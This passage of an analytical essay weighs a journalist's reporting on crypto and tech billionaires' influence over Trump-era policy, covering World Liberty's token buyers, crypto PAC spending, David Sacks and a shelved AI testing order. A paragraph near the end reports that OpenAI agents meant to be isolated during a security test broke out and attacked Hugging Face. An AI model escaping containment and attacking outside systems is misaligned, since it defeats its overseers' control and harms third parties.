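The industry also has a reasonable case. Companies complained that Gensler's SEC kept suing them instead of writing rules they could follow, and that complaint could be sincere even if they also spent heavily to make the rules lenient. Gensler replied that the rules were clear and the companies were ignoring them. Courts gave the industry some support. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that Ripple had broken securities law in its direct sales to institutions, but not in its sales to the public on exchanges. In January 2025 an appeals court found that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal to write new rules for Coinbase.

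### World Liberty's investors

World Liberty raised money by selling a token called WLFI. When Silverman began writing about it, buyers could vote on the company's plans but couldn't resell the token. Trump was entitled to 75 percent of the revenue from token sales. Foreigners, who can't legally donate to US campaigns, could buy WLFI. White notes that Sun, a foreign national, bought $75 million worth while the SEC was suing him. Silverman told Krugman that the company was essentially a "drop box" for people who wanted to give Trump money.

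In June 2025, Silverman (2025) reported in *The Shady Financial Past of a Major Trump Crypto Investor* that Andrei Grachev, the managing partner of DWF Labs, had a criminal record. DWF Labs, a trading firm in the United Arab Emirates, had bought $25 million of WLFI, and the watchdog group Accountable.US had already drawn attention to the purchase. Silverman cited a machine-translated sentencing document from a Moscow court, which showed that in 2015 Grachev and an accomplice admitted using a fake shipping company to steal cargo, including a large consignment of canned food. The judge gave Grachev a suspended three-year sentence and a fine. Grachev did not respond to Silverman's requests for comment.

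The evidence for other parts of the article is weaker. The later scam allegations come largely from aggrieved investors and a rival executive. Silverman also suggests that a former associate may hold luxury goods for Grachev, partly because her Porsche is covered in images of Deadpool, a superhero Grachev likes to post about. Silverman calls the $25 million "money well spent", but identifies no official favour that DWF Labs received for it.

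The other investigation began when an unknown company, Aqua 1 Foundation, announced in a June 2025 press release that it had bought $100 million of WLFI. Silverman (2025), in *Does Trump’s Biggest Crypto Backer Really Exist?*, searched business databases, including Emirati ones, and found no registration for the company. Its website was a month old, and its only named representative, "Dave Lee", had almost no online history. Neither Lee nor Aqua 1 answered him. A World Liberty representative acknowledged his questions but did not answer them before publication. Reuters also searched corporate registries and found almost nothing.

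Silverman soon published a follow-up arguing that Lee had worked for Web3Port, a crypto firm that several exchanges had banned over alleged market manipulation. He relied on matching biographical details and on a server that the two companies' websites shared. Aqua 1 said it had no ties to any unrelated entity, and Lee called the reporting factually incorrect. Neither specified an error, according to The Block's *World Liberty Financial’s $100 million investor Aqua 1 denies connection to Web3Port* (2025).

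Later reporting confirmed the link to Web3Port. Reuters' *Inside the Trump family's global crypto cash machine* identified the businessman behind Aqua 1 as Guren Zhou, who had led Web3Port. According to The Block's *World Liberty received $100 million from businessman investigated for money laundering* (2026), The New York Times reported in August 2026 that a Web3Port entity in the British Virgin Islands had changed its name to Aqua 1 two weeks before the purchase was announced. The Times also explained why Silverman had traced only $80 million from Aqua 1, reporting that a blockchain analysis firm had found that Web3Port bought another $20 million in January.

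So the company did exist, under a name Silverman could not have found in Emirati records, and he was right about where it came from. But he did not identify Zhou. His follow-up stressed what he believed was Lee's job at a Chinese state energy company, which made it look as if the money might come from the Chinese state. The Times could not establish the money's source. British police arrested Zhou in 2021 on suspicion of money laundering. The investigation was still active in July 2026, but prosecutors have not charged him. World Liberty says it followed all applicable laws, and the White House says Trump has no conflicts of interest.

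Other reporters uncovered a bigger deal, in which Emirati-backed investors bought 49 percent of World Liberty for a reported $500 million days before Trump's inauguration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two of the men who signed the deal hold senior posts at G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. The US later agreed to give G42 access to advanced AI chips. World Liberty told Fortune (2026) that any suggestion of a connection was "100% false".

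The payments to Trump are well documented, and his latest financial disclosure lists $236.25 million from World Liberty's token sales. It is much harder to establish what the buyers got in return. According to The Block, Silverman claimed in an earlier article that Sun had bribed Trump, citing the SEC's change of course after Sun's purchases. The timing is suspicious, but the SEC was retreating from crypto cases across the industry and might have paused its case against Sun anyway.

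### Fairshake in the 2026 midterms

In September 2026 the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, the broad market bill that the industry wanted most, after Democrats opposed it. Two months later Brown ran in Ohio for the Senate seat that Vance had vacated, and won despite the $64 million that crypto groups spent to stop him.

Fairshake's spokesman pointed out that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that most of those wins were expected. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. White argues that Fairshake spreads small sums across safe seats to reward loyalty and improve its win rate.

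The spending also leaned towards Republicans. According to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats. Some of the $36 million went into Democratic primaries, including about $10 million in a failed attempt to stop Juliana Stratton in Illinois.

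Fairshake did have some successes. It spent more than $13 million in Nebraska to protect Pete Ricketts, a Republican ally on the Senate Banking Committee, and he held his seat. The crypto industry also did better in competitive primaries, where White counts $30.8 million of its $48.5 million as spent on the winning side. Primaries draw fewer voters and less outside money than general elections, so each advertisement probably has more effect.

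Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and will be able to issue subpoenas. Ripple's chief legal officer, Stu Alderoty, was asked before the election whether Democrats would investigate Trump's crypto businesses, and he said that "the writing is on the wall". An investigation could seek the bank records that would show where Aqua 1's $100 million came from.

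## Is AI policy shaped by billionaire power, as Silverman argues?

Silverman views AI with the suspicion he developed while covering crypto, but he has done less original reporting on AI. His argument is scattered across several articles and interviews. He thinks tech billionaires see AI as the last big bet open to them and resent anyone who would limit it. In his account, their support for Trump brought them government jobs and access to the president, and federal AI policy then served their investments.

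The idea of a last bet comes partly from Thiel. Silverman told Krugman in October 2025 that he had heard Thiel talk of AI as the only thing remaining, and he wondered whether Silicon Valley had run out of ideas. "Only" is too strong, because Silverman (2026), in *Why Elon Musk's Latest Mega Merger Is Little More than Vaporware*, lists robotics, self-driving vehicles and space exploration alongside AI among Musk's big bets. But the AI bet is large. Musk's company xAI was reportedly spending $1 billion a month in 2025 and announced another $20 billion of funding in January 2026, so any rule that delayed its products could be expensive.

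The resentment is older than the AI boom. Silverman told Krugman that Larry Page, the Google co-founder, once wished for an island with no rules where companies could test new technology. He also agreed with Krugman that these men's attitudes had changed before ChatGPT existed. So AI can't be why they first turned right, though it may explain much of what they wanted once Trump had won.

Silverman compared the tech donors' access to that of the energy executives who met privately with Vice President Dick Cheney under George W. Bush. Those meetings were a scandal at the time, he said, whereas the tech donors became almost partners in Trump's campaign. But he said in the same conversation that power still lies with the president, who could use government contracts or even immigration status against Musk.

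### Musk's investors and the Gulf

Silverman's reporting on AI is mostly about who owns Musk's companies. In *Elon Musk's AI Grift*, Silverman (2025) returned to the list of X shareholders that he had persuaded a court to release. xAI bought X in March 2025 by giving X's investors shares in the combined company, so the list also identified some of xAI's owners, although it gave no amounts. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with $250 billion of new SpaceX shares. Any Saudi investors who kept their stakes would now own part of a company that launches satellites for the US military.

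Silverman argues that some of these investors care more about access to Musk than about profit. He says that nothing else explains why they would fund the Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling business, which has mostly failed. But investors often lose money on ideas they sincerely believed in. The deal that combined X and xAI valued them at $113 billion, and by February 2026 they were valued at $250 billion, partly because investors had put in more money. An investor could want a share of that growth without wanting access to Musk.

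*The Grim Spectacle of Trump's Gaudy Saudi Summit* (Silverman, 2025) describes a White House dinner in November 2025 for Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince. The guests included Musk, Sacks, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Afterwards the administration let Nvidia sell tens of thousands of its chips to companies run by the Saudi and Emirati governments. American officials had been openly discussing such exports since Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, so the dinner more likely celebrated the deal than produced it, although the timing makes the deal look like a reward.

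Silverman also notes that the Pentagon announced an AI contract of up to $200 million with xAI six days after the company's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler". This is weak evidence of political favour because Musk had already broken with Trump by then, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts as well.

None of these articles documents a conversation in which a tech billionaire asked Trump to change an AI rule. Others, including The New York Times and Politico, reported on that.

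### Did Musk's circle change Trump's mind?

In his autumn 2024 essay for The New Republic, Silverman wrote that Musk and his network had changed Trump's mind about AI regulation. But Trump had already promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. That was only about five weeks after Biden signed the order, and seven months before Musk endorsed Trump. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024.

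Trump's tone on AI may have shifted in 2024. In February he told Fox Business that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there, and by the summer he was talking more about staying ahead of China. The investors who met him in those months could have encouraged the change in tone, but he had already chosen the policy.

Musk is also an unlikely source of the case against AI rules. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In August 2024, weeks after endorsing Trump, he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Musk's allies disagreed about AI, so it isn't clear what position they would have persuaded Trump to take as a group.

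### From Biden's order to the fight over state laws

Trump kept his promise on January 20, 2025, with a repeal that ended the safety-test reporting Biden had required. Three days later he asked Sacks and other officials for an AI action plan. He launched the plan in July at an event that Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, helped host. Fortune (2025) called the day a victory lap for the "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and named Sacks as their leader in Washington.

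The industry had more trouble in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Many state officials objected, including Republican governors. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. It failed even though Republicans controlled both houses and badly wanted to pass the bill it was part of, which suggests that tech money can't simply buy AI policy.

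A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. In December 2025 Trump tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so he signed one directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The order also called for a national law to replace the state laws, but only Congress could pass one.

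Silverman's argument fits the president's decisions better than it fits the votes in Congress. Sacks and his allies mostly got what Trump could give them on his own. They did much worse when they needed to persuade senators who would have to defend the result in their own states.

### Sacks's case for fewer rules

Sacks gives two main reasons for his policy. He believes the United States is in a potentially existential race with China and that regulation would make it fall behind. He also argues that companies can't reasonably follow fifty different sets of state rules, and that small ones would suffer most because they can't afford the lawyers.

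The argument about state laws is reasonable for a small company that sells AI software nationwide. It applies much less to rules aimed at a few huge developers, such as the law California passed in 2025, whose heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Blocking state laws before Congress passes a national one would also leave many AI products with no specific rules.

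Sacks's China argument is in tension with some of his other advice. He favoured letting Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, arguing that a ban would give the market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Many security experts replied that the chips would help Chinese laboratories catch up. The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* quotes The New York Times as reporting that Sacks's recommendations sometimes went against national security advice and alarmed White House colleagues. The Times estimated that removing obstacles for AI companies could bring Nvidia and others up to $200 billion in new sales.

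Sacks is also suspicious of the companies that ask for regulation. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had renewed calls for AI rules. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that fear of AI was becoming a panic. Large companies may well benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, but their warnings could still be true.

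### Did Sacks profit from his post?

Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House gave Sacks waivers for both crypto and AI, on the grounds that he had sold or was selling many of his holdings and that the rest were too small a share of his wealth to influence him. The New York Times still counted 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. According to KQED's *How Trump’s AI Czar Is Benefiting From Policies He Sets*, the Times found that he had helped shape policies that benefited himself and his Silicon Valley friends. Sacks denied any conflict of interest and dismissed the Times article.

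The number 449 may overstate Sacks's financial interest in AI, because so many software start-ups now describe themselves as AI companies and some of the stakes may be worth very little. Sacks had also opposed this kind of regulation for years, so he might have given Trump the same advice without any AI investments. It is still fair to criticize the waivers, because they left the public to trust that a man with hundreds of investments in an industry could separate its interests from the country's.

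In *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, goes further than the Times and accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to benefit the industry. George Packer, a staff writer at The Atlantic, also reported on Sacks and discussed him in Fresh Air's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026). Silverman identified Sacks as a political figure in 2022, but other journalists did most of the reporting on what Sacks did in the White House.

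Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026, when his time as a temporary government employee ran out, and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In September, *A Radicalized Silicon Valley Is Shaping Trump's AI Policies* (Goodman, 2026) still described him as a primary voice in the room when Trump took advice on AI.

### The order Trump did not sign in May 2026

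The best evidence for Silverman's argument comes from two months after Sacks left. Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model because its hacking abilities were so strong. Officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing, which would have let companies voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

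On May 21, Trump indefinitely postponed signing the AI executive order, when technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the event. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned Trump that day, and that Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. According to Politico, he then told Trump that voluntary testing would in practice become a licensing system, and that a later president could easily make the testing compulsory.

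Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, which is close to what Sacks had been arguing. There were other possible reasons for not signing. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who would do the testing, and the White House chief of staff had just publicly rebuked another adviser who wanted something like drug approval for AI. But these disputes had been going on for some time and the signing was still due to go ahead that day, so the calls probably made the difference.

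It is harder to say that the AI industry got its way, because two of its leading companies lost. Musk and Zuckerberg were building competing models, so their calls might have been meant to protect their own release schedules. Musk's position had also changed considerably since he supported compulsory safety rules in California. He already owned xAI then, so owning an AI company doesn't explain the change by itself.

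AI companies still faced government constraints after the order was shelved. According to Kahn, the White House was stopping Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI faced less scrutiny over a model that was nearly as capable. Without written rules, the companies depended more on Trump and his staff. This helps billionaires who can reach the president directly, but it also gives him considerable power over them.

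### Republicans, voters and the midterms

Trump's supporters were divided too. In the week of the planned signing, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models first. The institute's poll may exaggerate support for its own cause, but Kahn notes that other polls also found most Republicans worried about AI.

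The industry tried to repeat crypto's success in elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman helped fund, followed Fairshake's model and opposed candidates who wanted strict state AI laws. The Lever's *What Tech Wants* presents the 2026 midterms as the battlefield for the industry's war on AI rules. But industry money also went to the other side. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules.

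*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It also argues that AI decided few races outside local contests and ballot measures, so the results aren't clear proof that voters punished the industry. They do show that a large campaign fund could not secure the Congress its donors wanted. The article says strong AI legislation is much more likely, although Trump could still veto it.

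In September, Trump called the fear that superintelligence could threaten humanity a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026), and promised not to allow a slowdown. The following week he told the United Nations that the country would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The next day, AI company chiefs told world leaders there that they wanted some form of international regulation. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, described the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as remarkably durable.

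In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI czar. Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). Replacing a venture capitalist with an intelligence chief suggested that Trump had begun to take security more seriously. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. But two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any form of robust regulation, according to Bloomberg.

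Trump seems to dislike the idea of regulation but to respond to whichever danger or adviser is most pressing, rather than simply follow donors' instructions. Sacks's influence probably depends on this, since a late phone call works best on someone who hasn't firmly decided.

### What Silverman thinks of AI itself

Silverman writes about AI mainly in terms of power, money and hype. In *Elon Musk's AI Grift* he worries about surveillance, deportations, pollution from xAI's Memphis data centre, and employers using AI to replace workers or weaken their independence. He calls the belief that artificial general intelligence will solve every human problem "plainly religious", and treats disputes about how to align AI with human values as quarrels between sects. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. But he spends little time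 on the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems, which is the main reason many researchers want them regulated.

In February 2026 Silverman wrote that the industry's plans, including superintelligence, universal wealth and data centres in space, were "always well beyond the next horizon". This was soon out of date, at least on the abilities of AI. In October 2025 Krugman had told him about a company that thought its model had solved open mathematical problems when it had only found answers in obscure papers. Less than a year later, as Live Science reported, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

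The danger Silverman mostly passes over became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Silverman may still be right about other parts of the industry's plans, since universal wealth has not arrived and a mathematical proof does not reduce the cost of launching a data centre.

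Silverman's argument about political power does not depend on AI being a bubble. Rich men can lobby for a technology whether or not it works. Sacks's call to Trump would have mattered either way, and arguably matters more if the models are powerful, because the order he opposed was about testing them. Silverman's account of why investors cling to AI is easier to challenge. He told Krugman that their narrow focus might reflect a "poverty of imagination", but after the results of 2026 it could just as easily reflect good judgement about where the money was.
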